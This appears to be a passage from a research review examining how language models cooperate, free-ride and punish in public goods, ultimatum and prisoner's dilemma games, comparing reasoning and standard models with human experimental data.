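A model may behave like people because it responds to the situation as they do, or because it repeats the experiment's published result from its training data. Changing the payoffs can help distinguish these explanations. Bin Tareaf made such changes in four games, but not in the public goods game.

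In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so accepting less than 40 was a mistake. Bin Tareaf gave every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points.

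Only R1-Distill set the correct threshold, rejecting offers up to 37 points in more than 95 percent of games and accepting offers of 40 or more. Two models moved their threshold part of the way to the correct value, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three did not change it. Another three never showed a clear threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40.

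The remaining model, Qwen3-32B, had no threshold in the ordinary game but had one at 30 points in the altered version, which is close to the published human value but wrong for the new payoffs. In an altered prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always gave a higher payoff, it cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but defecting had no benefit in the altered version.

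Qwen3-32B is also the only model whose contributions to the public good declined. Its behavior in the other two games makes it more likely that this decline, too, repeats a published pattern, but doesn't prove it, since a model may recall one experiment and respond normally to another. Raising the return on a contributed point above 1 would test this explanation directly. Contributing everything would then be the selfish choice, so a model that still reduced its contributions over time would probably be repeating the published pattern.

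### Small models and large ones

All twelve models Bin Tareaf tested were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but they cannot show how the largest models behave. They also can't be extrapolated to larger models, because contributions changed with size in opposite directions in two model families. In the Qwen3 family, final-round contributions fell from 100 percent at 4 and 8 billion parameters to 50 percent at 14 billion and zero at 32 billion. In the older Qwen2.5 family, they rose from 48 percent at 7 billion to 79 percent at 14 billion.

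Results from the small models can refute general claims about language models. The eleven models played the same game so differently that no single model can represent language models as a class. The much larger models in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment differed as widely. Under identical instructions to maximise earnings, GPT-4o steadily contributed half of its endowment, while Qwen Plus contributed nothing.

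Newer commercial models have shown some of the same insensitivity to payoffs, though in a different game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six copies of a model started with 40 units each and could each pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a known probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%.

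When the risk is below one half, the group does best if nobody contributes. Above one half, it does best by reaching the target exactly, for example with 20 units from each player. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although every unit paid in was then lost. Comparing contributions with the group's best outcome in this way is close to the payoff test that the public goods benchmark lacks.

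The original prompt referred to a "climate account" and to a target that the group "must" reach. Neutral wording made little difference to contributions at zero risk. Telling the agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced these contributions in most models, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

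## Experiments that vary how much a model reasons

In the institution-choice game, o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode far more than the standard models did. That comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause, because reasoning models also differ from standard ones in their training. Li and Shirado therefore began with one standard model, GPT-4o, and varied how much it wrote before choosing.

### More reasoning in the same model

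GPT-4o played one round of a public goods game in a group of four. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. Contributions were doubled and split equally among the four players, so each contribution left the contributor 50 points worse off and gave the other three players 50 points each. The prompt gave the model no goal and described future interaction as uncertain.

When GPT-4o answered straight away, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. In the chain-of-thought condition, it had to write a set number of reasoning steps before answering. Contributions fell by about 60 percent with five or six steps, and GPT-4o contributed in only 33 percent of trials with 15 steps, so most of the drop came with the first five or six. In a separate test of what Li and Shirado call reflection, GPT-4o saw its own first answer and could revise it, which lowered contributions by 57.7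 percent.

Differences in training cannot explain these results, since the model was the same throughout. But it is unclear what in the extra text mattered, because Li and Shirado had no condition in which GPT-4o wrote just as much about something other than the decision. In the reflection experiment, the chance to revise may simply have made the model more likely to change its answer, whatever that answer was. Nearly all the first answers were contributions, so such changes would mostly lower contributions. This is less likely to explain the chain-of-thought result, because 33 percent is well below the 50 percent that random choices would produce.

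Contributing was also always Option A. Option order strongly affected some models in Bin Tareaf's tests, and Li and Shirado list this kind of bias among their limitations. It is unlikely to be the main cause here, because GPT-4o chose Option A in only 13 of 100 trials in another of Li and Shirado's games, where that option was to punish.

### Standard and reasoning models in six games

Li and Shirado then compared five standard models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies, again with 100 trials per game. Besides the public goods game, the models played a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which a player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. Each cell in the table gives the standard model first and the reasoning model second.

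| Models compared | Contributed to the public good | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Points given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41.0 → 32.1 |
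| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 64% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50.0 → 9.9 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all 15 comparisons. The size of the difference varied widely, even in the last two rows, where the researchers turned thinking on and off instead of switching to another model. Thinking lowered contributions to the public good by 6 percentage points in Claude and by 64 in Qwen.

The standard models also differed from one another. DeepSeek-V3 contributed about as rarely as the reasoning model o1, although it had never free-ridden in the institution-choice game. The two experiments differed in many ways, including whether the choice was all-or-nothing and how many rounds were played. Such details apparently affect this model's cooperation as much as reasoning affects that of other models.

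The three punishment games gave less consistent results. In the ultimatum game, each model set the lowest offer out of 100 points that it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model gave 50 points to a partner who returned nothing. In third-party punishment, the model observed one player take points from another. In the last two games, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

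| Models compared | Lowest acceptable offer | Punished the partner | Punished as an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

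Every reasoning version punished an unhelpful partner less often than its standard counterpart. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished in every trial when they were outsiders. Li and Shirado write in their abstract that reasoning models consistently reduce both cooperation and norm enforcement. Their results support this claim for cooperation but not for enforcement.

### Groups with different shares of reasoning agents

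Li and Shirado also formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every proportion and had each group play a ten-round game 100 times. Groups made up only of GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 gained 740. These figures appear to leave out the 100 points that each player received every round, because each contribution makes the group 100 points richer, so four players contributing in all ten rounds would gain 4,000. If those points are included, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740. The o1 groups were then about 40 percent poorer, a large gap but much smaller than the one between the published figures.

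In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. GPT-4o then contributed less, and its contributions fell more steeply in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed slightly more when they played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset this drop. In groups with two of each, contributions started at 57.5 percent and ended below 50 percent.

### Whether people behave the same way

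Li and Shirado took their title from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), in which David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies of people playing economic games. People who decided quickly cooperated more, and the researchers concluded that people are cooperative by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. Li and Shirado argue that language models follow the same pattern.

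Speed alone does not prove this, since generous people may just find the decision easier. Researchers in two of the ten studies therefore controlled how long people took to decide. In one, students played a public goods game in groups of four, with contributions doubled as in Li and Shirado's game. Some had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Those under time pressure contributed 15.31 percentage points more.

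That figure leaves out everyone who broke the time limit, which can create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of people are quick and contribute 70 percent, the other half are slow and contribute 50 percent, and time pressure has no effect on anyone. Both conditions then average 60 percent. But if the researchers drop the slow people from the time-pressure condition for answering too late, its average rises to 70 percent. With everyone included, the difference in the original study was 8.6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.84 to 19.00.

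Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (*Registered Replication Report*, 2017) repeated the experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories, each of which registered its plan beforehand. Among all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait (95 percent confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). When the researchers counted only participants who had kept to the time limits, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more. They consider selection, as in the example above, the most straightforward explanation.

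Time pressure made people decide faster, even though about two thirds of those under it missed the 10-second limit. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, people under time pressure took between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds on average, and those who had to wait took between 22 and 33.7 seconds. The extra time made no measurable difference to how much people gave.

Other experiments on people have had mixed results. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure raised contributions when they presented the game as a competition, but not when they presented it in the usual way. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports finding intuitive cooperation in an experiment designed to get more people to keep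 to the time limits. It also notes that 12 earlier tests by groups independent of the original team had found no positive effect of time pressure.

Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, combined 82 experiments with 29,087 participants. They found a small positive effect of intuition on cooperation overall, but no discernible effect when they excluded six experiments that encouraged people to rely on emotion instead of reason. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (2020) also found little support for an effect of intuition in games about giving.

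The parallel between people and GPT-4o is weak. People who decide quickly tend to give more, but making people decide quickly does not seem to make them more generous. In GPT-4o, extra reasoning steps lowered contributions by 63 percentage points. If anything, the human replication suggests that people and GPT-4o respond differently to further thought. Li and Shirado acknowledge that the human result is contested and point out that a machine could equally well have given little at first and more after reflection.

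### Newer models

The models in Li and Shirado's experiments date from 2024 and 2025. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, some released in 2026, in 38 games. Ten of these games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games with returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Affonso publishes only one cooperation rate per model for all ten games combined, so readers cannot see the public goods results separately.

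Three of the models were thinking versions of other models in the set, and thinking made little difference to cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without thinking and 39.3 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without thinking and 26.5 percent with it. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, cooperated 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for V3, whereas Li and Shirado had found that R1 cooperated less than V3.

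The effect may be smaller partly because Affonso's standard models also wrote out some reasoning before each choice. In Li and Shirado's first experiment, a few steps of such reasoning produced most of the drop in cooperation. Most of Affonso's games also lasted ten rounds or more against a partner who could retaliate, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

Differences between developers' models were much larger. The four most capable Claude models cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano did so 1.5 percent of the time. Affonso cites averages showing that people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute 37.7 percent of their endowment in public goods games.

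Affonso also reports that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's models, from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, and rose across Google's, from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. The OpenAI series starts with GPT-4o Mini and ends with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell steeply, from 50.3 to 6.3 percent. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so cooperation did not decline steadily across all of OpenAI's models. Google's rise did not continue either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7 against 56.2 percent).

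Affonso suggests that Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more because of how the company trains them, but the models also had different partners. The smaller models played against one another and against simple programs, while the most capable ones played only against the programs, with one trial per combination. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated about 72 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's about 50 percent.

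This matters because both models mostly copied their partners' previous moves. Opus cooperated in 92.8 percent of rounds after a partner had cooperated and in 4.5 percent after a partner had defected. If its partners had been as uncooperative as Haiku's, Opus would have cooperated in about 49 percent of rounds after the first, instead of 68 percent. Haiku cooperated in 37 percent. By this estimate, the difference between their partners explains more than half of the gap between the two models. The estimate may be too high, because some of the programs cooperated with Opus only because Opus had cooperated with them.

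### The last round

Affonso told the models how many rounds they would play. People who know how many rounds a prisoner's dilemma will last typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round. The table shows cooperation rates in the ten-round games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
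| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round nine, but only Gemini stopped in round ten. Gemini evidently cooperated while its partner could still respond, but it did not follow backward induction all the way, which would have meant defecting from the start. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. The first explanation does not fit Claude Sonnet 4.5 well, because its cooperation fell by almost half in the last round.

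*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 with and without reasoning. The reasoning versions responded more strongly to their partner's strategy, and they also differed from one another in the last round. In a harmony game, where cooperating earns the most whatever the partner does, the reasoning versions cooperated every time, but the standard versions did not.

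Reasoning lowered cooperation in Li and Shirado's one-shot games, where cooperating was costly and players had no earlier moves to respond to. In longer games with newer models, it had little effect on average cooperation, and it increased cooperation where cooperating was the profitable choice. Li and Shirado's finding therefore doesn't hold as a general rule about reasoning models. A direct test would turn reasoning on and off in a 2026 model playing an ordinary public goods game, but no one seems to have run that experiment yet.

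### Why reasoning might lower cooperation

A model that reasons may recognize the game and repeat the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found some evidence of recognition, since o1-mini often cited the Nash equilibrium. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes a transcript in which a model calls its task "a classic game theory scenario" and identifies it as the public goods game, but then contributes $20 of its $100 rather than nothing.

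Results from games with unusual payoffs also suggest that reasoning models work out what the payoffs imply, rather than mainly recalling a memorized answer. A model that had memorized "defect" would have defected at least some of the time in the harmony game. In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, the small reasoning model R1-Distill was the only model to adjust its threshold correctly.

The models may do the calculation correctly but assume that they should maximize their own points. Li and Shirado's prompt named no goal, yet in one five-step trial GPT-4o began by clarifying the objective and ended by "accounting for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest". Some later experiments cannot test this explanation because their prompts state the goal. For example, the public goods prompt in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tells each model to maximize its final payout, so a model that contributes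 nothing is following instructions.

These models sometimes gave up points, which does not fit a selfish goal. A player who cared only about points would give nothing in the dictator game, but o1 gave away 42 points on average. Such a player would also accept any positive offer in the ultimatum game and never pay to punish in a single-round game, but DeepSeek-R1 turned down offers below about 22 points and paid to punish a stranger in all 100 trials.

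Oddly, o1 gave up 42 points in the dictator game to make one partner 42 points richer, but in the public goods game it usually refused to give up 50 points to make three others 150 points richer in total. Perhaps it refused because it expected the others to keep their points. A lone contributor ends up with 50 points while everyone else has 150, which even a player who cares about fairness would want to avoid. Some of what Li and Shirado call greed may be pessimism about others. Asking the models to predict the other players' choices would help tell the two apart.

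Li and Shirado suggest a third cause, the tasks on which companies train and test reasoning models. Many of these tasks resemble board games or exams, in which success means outperforming others, and models may also try to outperform others in games where everyone can gain. Exams don't quite fit this description, since one model's correct answer doesn't lower another's score. A more plausible version is that training rewards a model for raising a single score, and the model treats its own points in the game as that score.

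The evidence that training models to reason lowers their contributions is indirect. GPT-4o was not trained as a reasoning model, yet its contributions collapsed when it wrote out more steps, so the drop can occur without such training. The training also does not always produce a drop, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had it and still contributed in 93 percent of trials with thinking on. It may still have made the drop larger in some models, such as Qwen3-30B. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of one model to reason, one on tasks with a single score and the other on tasks that also reward it for what others gain.

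## Whether individual agents decide as individual people do

### Two groups with the same average

Suppose two groups of four play with 20 tokens per player, a return of 0.4 and the option to punish, and every player gives 18 tokens in every round. Members of the first group, the unconditional one, give 18 whatever happens and never punish. Members of the second, conditional group would rather give 80 percent of the others' average contribution in the previous round, but they match that average because the others would punish anyone who gave less.

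The two groups' recorded results are identical, and this includes the punishment figures, because nobody in the conditional group has given the others a reason to punish. The groups differ only in what their members would do if the game changed.

| Change to the game | Unconditional group | Conditional group |
|---|---|---|
| Players can no longer punish | Everyone still gives 18 | 14.4 tokens each in the next round, about 2 by the tenth |
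| A player who never contributes replaces one member | The other three still give 18 | The other three punish the newcomer, and give 12 each in the next round and 8 in the one after |
| Players learn that this is the last round | Everyone still gives 18 | 18 if members punish out of anger, 14.4 if they punish only to influence later rounds |

Removing punishment or adding a free-rider clearly separates the groups. Announcing the last round may not separate them, because people often punish even when doing so can't bring any benefit in later rounds. Nearly everyone in Gürerk's punishment-only groups still gave everything in the last round.

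The Erfurt students behaved more like the conditional group, since they gave far less outside the sanctioning institution than inside it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues never removed the sanctions from Llama's games, so its average of more than 18 tokens does not show which kind of player Llama resembles.

### Contributions under 360 combinations of settings

Teo made several changes of this kind in June 2026, using Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The agents played the same ten-round game as the students in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, and the 96 students from St. Gallen were the human benchmark.

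The 360 combinations came from six model sizes (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, two kinds of training and three ways of presenting the task (neutrally, as teamwork or as a competition). The training produced either a base model, which continues a text, or an instruction-tuned model, which has learned to follow requests. Each combination had 24 groups, the same number as the students formed.

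The students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The agents' contributions rose on average at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round. Over ten rounds, that is a rise of 1 or 2 tokens for the agents, compared with a fall of about 8 for the students. The agents' contributions declined in only a few combinations, all of which used the model with 3 billion parameters and the competitive wording. The steepest of these declines, 0.63 tokens per round, was smaller than the students'.

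Instruction tuning raised first-round contributions more than any other setting. Higher temperatures spread the agents' choices out, but around a single typical amount, whereas a human group mixes free-riders with generous players. Teo compared the whole distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. A value of 0.4 means that, for some number of tokens, the share of agents who gave that many or fewer differs from the share of students who did by 40 percentage points. The statistic averaged about 0.4 or higher at every model size.

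Combining agents with different settings brought their relative spread to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200 and well above the 0.109 for agents that shared one setting. Even with a similar spread, the mixture may not contain the same kinds of player as the human sample.

Teo also asked agents directly how much they would give if each of the other three gave a stated amount between 0 and 20. The slope of the answers is the number of extra tokens an agent gives for each extra token from the others. Among human conditional cooperators, the slope is about 0.5 to 0.7. For the largest model, it was between 0.47 and 0.70, depending on temperature, and for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was between 0.12 and 0.23.

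The largest model described a human-like response to others, but its contributions did not decline as people's do. The positive slope may not reflect a response to others, because the stated amount was the only number that changed in these prompts, and a model that tends to repeat numbers from its prompt would also produce a positive slope.

### The announced ending

Teo told some agents that the game would last ten rounds and others that each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the number of rounds was not fixed. Smaller models and base models contributed about the same in both versions.

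An open ending gives even a selfish player a reason to contribute. If everyone contributes fully, each player earns 32 tokens per round. A player who stops contributing earns 44 once, but only 20 in each later round if the others then stop too. Stopping therefore gains the player 12 tokens now and loses 12 in every later round, which is a net loss on average if the chance of another round is above one half.

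The largest model therefore responded in the right direction at 80 percent, but it may just associate lasting relationships with cooperation rather than having worked out the incentives. Adding a version with a probability below one half would help distinguish these explanations, because a selfish player who did the calculation would then contribute nothing. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 did not respond to changes in this probability, although such changes strongly affect how much people cooperate.

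In another version, the prompt included the sentence "This is the final round." The largest model gave its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, and Teo treats the exception as noise. People usually give somewhat less in the last round, and a selfish player would give nothing.

The sample prompt for this test describes a ten-round task but announces the final round after listing the results of only two. If the agents in the experiment saw such a short history, the announcement contradicted the rest of their instructions, and ignoring it would be less surprising. Some of the larger models in Affonso's games did stop cooperating in the last round, so language models do not all play the last round as they played the earlier ones.

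### Punishment and its targets

When Teo added a punishment stage, the agents' final-round contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. In people, punishment raises them by about 12 tokens. The table shows average final-round contributions by instruction-tuned agents with neutral instructions. Teo gave the sanction four different names, including "deduction", which the main comparison uses, but kept its price and effect the same.

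| Parameters | No punishment | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | – | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | – | – | – |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

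In Bin Tareaf's experiment, several models already gave almost everything, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions. These agents, by contrast, could have given between 4 and 12 tokens more, but did not. The size of the drop is less certain, because at 14 billion parameters contributions differed by almost 5 tokens between "points" and "punishment", more than twice the drop in the main comparison.

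Of the four names, "punishment" drew the highest contributions from agents at three of the four sizes. Teo does not report how much agents punished under each name, so this result does not settle whether the word made agents in the institution-choice experiment reluctant to punish. The program also counted any reply it could not read as zero punishment.

At three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), agents who contributed more received more punishment, while at 32 billion, agents who contributed less received more. Revenge explains some of the punishment of high contributors among people, but it seems to have played little part among the agents, since the punishment an agent received hardly predicted how much it assigned in the next round (the correlations ran from −0.13 to 0.12).

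Teo suggests that agents punished conspicuous contributors by reflex, because they already did so in round one. That is true of agents with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but those with 7 billion punished low contributors in round one and conspicuous ones only later. Teo regards the findings about whom agents punished as preliminary, because they also changed when the sanction was given a different name.

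### Whether the results require levels of reasoning

Teo explains this with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. In Teo's account, a language model recognises the type of game, retrieves a level it learned in training, and keeps to that level instead of learning as the game goes on.

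The theory works best in the beauty contest, a guessing game in which the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-1 players guess 33.3, level-2 players guess 22.2, and players who repeat the reasoning indefinitely guess zero. People guess about 37 on average. Teo also had the Qwen models play this game, and among four of the six sizes, larger models mostly guessed lower.

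The classification is fragile for the other two sizes. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This is less than one step down from 50 but exactly two steps down from 100, the highest number allowed, so the model's level depends on the starting point the researcher assumes. The model with 3 billion parameters guessed about 0.91 at one numerical precision and about 44.51 at another, which would change its classification from very deep reasoning to almost none.

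In the public goods game, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so selfish players give zero at level 1 and at every higher level of reasoning. Teo instead uses the slope of an agent's responses to measure its depth of reasoning. But giving more because others give more is a sign of fairness or imitation, and does not require an extra step of reasoning about what they will do.

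Contributions could also stay flat even if the agents learned during the game. Suppose each agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average in the previous round. If all four start at 10, each gives 4 + 6 = 10 again, so contributions stay at 10 even though every agent responds to the others. If they start at 8, contributions rise to 8.8 and then 9.3. The slope of 0.6 is within the human range, so the difference from people could lie in how much the agents would give if others gave nothing. Teo reports the slopes but not that amount. Teo also wrote a prompt asking agents to predict the others' next contributions, but reports no results from it.

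A simpler description, in which agents start from a fairly generous default and stay near what they and the others have been giving, fits the public goods results about as well. Teo says the level-k label describes how the models behave, not what they compute. If so, the label adds little to the finding that none of the settings reproduced the human decline.

### Group trends and individual choices in a network

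Individual rules are hard to identify in public goods games because players choose an amount to contribute. When there are only two choices, researchers can count how often a player cooperates after each kind of event. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did this with a prisoner's dilemma played on a network, which is useful here as a test of method. Each player made one choice per round that applied to all neighbours. Two neighbours who cooperated earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperating neighbour, and every other payoff was zero.

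The researchers ran nine open-weight models on a regular network of 625 players with four neighbours each. The models cooperated at very different rates, and the researchers used the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, for the rest of the study. Picking the best of nine makes a close match to that average more likely than picking a model beforehand would, so tests that were not used to choose the model are more informative.

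They then added a network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each, and versions in which the neighbours changed every round. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated. The standard deviation across players, in brackets, measures how much individuals differed.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
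| Varying number of neighbours, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Four neighbours, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Varying number of neighbours, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Average cooperation among agents and people differed by 4 to 9 percentage points, and in both groups it fell early and then levelled off. But in three of the four networks, the agents differed far less from one another than the people did. The exception was the fixed network with varying numbers of neighbours, perhaps because the agents there started in different situations.

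Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the agents with a very crude simulation in which players make no decisions. Each player cooperates at random with the same probability, set to the human average. In at least two of the four networks, this simulation came closer than the language model to the human spread of individual cooperation rates, though it had the advantage of starting from the right average.

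Agents differed most from people in how they responded to their neighbours. The researchers estimated how likely players were to cooperate given what their neighbours had just done, separately for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. On the fixed regular network, the cooperation rates of agents that had just cooperated typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Among players who had just defected, cooperative neighbours had the opposite effect on agents' likelihood of cooperating from the effect they had on people's.

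Some of the human players may have chosen at random, so the researchers replaced 20 percent of the agents with players that did the same. On the fixed regular network, this brought the round-to-round changes in cooperation closer to those of the human groups and cut the error after cooperating from about 40 to 26 points. Adding random players can therefore make a group behave more like a human group without making the remaining agents decide more like people.

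Changing the partners is another way to test the rule. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with shuffled ones, as one would expect if they care whether their partner cooperates in return. Most of the open-weight models either cooperated a lot in both conditions or cooperated more when partners were shuffled.

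### Agreement across 121 two-player games

The best evidence of agreement comes from games that people played only once. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played two-player games with randomly chosen payoffs. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned between 0 and 10 and the defector between 5 and 15. The whole-number payoffs in these ranges give 121 games, some of which are prisoner's dilemmas.

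The researchers had each of three small models play every game 20 times and compared its average cooperation in each game with people's. Llama-3.1-8B came closest, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 121 games, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium. Llama's typical error was about 18 percentage points, compared with 31 for the equilibrium. Qwen2.5-7B matched the equilibrium more closely than it matched people.

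It is fair to say that Llama's average cooperation rose and fell with the payoffs as people's did, which is a much harder test to pass than matching a single average. This is not a match between individuals, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues did not aim for one.

The human data show why that matters. The original researchers had sorted the players into types by the rule they seemed to follow:

| Type | Share of players | Cooperates when |
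|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | the other player cannot end up ahead |
| Pessimist | 21% | cooperating avoids the worst outcome |
| Optimist | 20% | mutual cooperation offers the best outcome |
| Trustful | 17% | always |
| Undefined | 12% | at random |

In a prisoner's dilemma, only the trustful players and about half of the undefined ones would cooperate, which is 23 percent of all players. A population of identical agents that each cooperate 23 percent of the time would have the same average, although none of them always or never cooperates. The two populations would behave very differently if the game were repeated.

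When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. The choices matched the human pattern only after the researchers rewrote the instructions, led the model through steps of reasoning, and used Qwen to discard replies that contained mathematical or logical errors. The human data were not filtered for such errors. Because the researchers could have fitted their method to known results, they preregistered a test of Llama's predictions for new payoffs, for which there were no human data.

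Single-round games end before players can react to what the others have done. Llama-3.1-8B also played Bin Tareaf's public goods game over multiple rounds. It matched people in the first round, but its contributions then rose over time, while people's contributions fall.

### Fixed free-riders and mixed groups

Researchers can test how group members respond to a particular behaviour by adding a scripted player. To interpret agents' responses, they need to know how people respond in the same position, which is less obvious than the example of the conditional group suggests. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, added a simple program to each group of three people for ten rounds. The program always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The researchers told participants either that this fourth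 player was a person or that it was an AI.

Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and fell to between 30 and 40. Contributions in groups with the free-riding program were between those in groups with the other two programs, and all three followed much the same path. Participants saw only the group's total, which two other people also affected, so they could not tell that one member was giving nothing.

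Mutzner and colleagues report that the program's strategy had no significant effect, but their statistical model controls for what the others gave in the previous round. That amount includes the program's contribution, so the model leaves out the main way a free-rider would discourage conditional cooperators. Participants gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, but the response was weak, and their own previous contribution better predicted their next one.

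The label made almost no difference. Participants gave 0.4 fewer tokens when they believed the fourth player was an AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the analysis treats the 236 participants as independent although they influenced one another in groups of three. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

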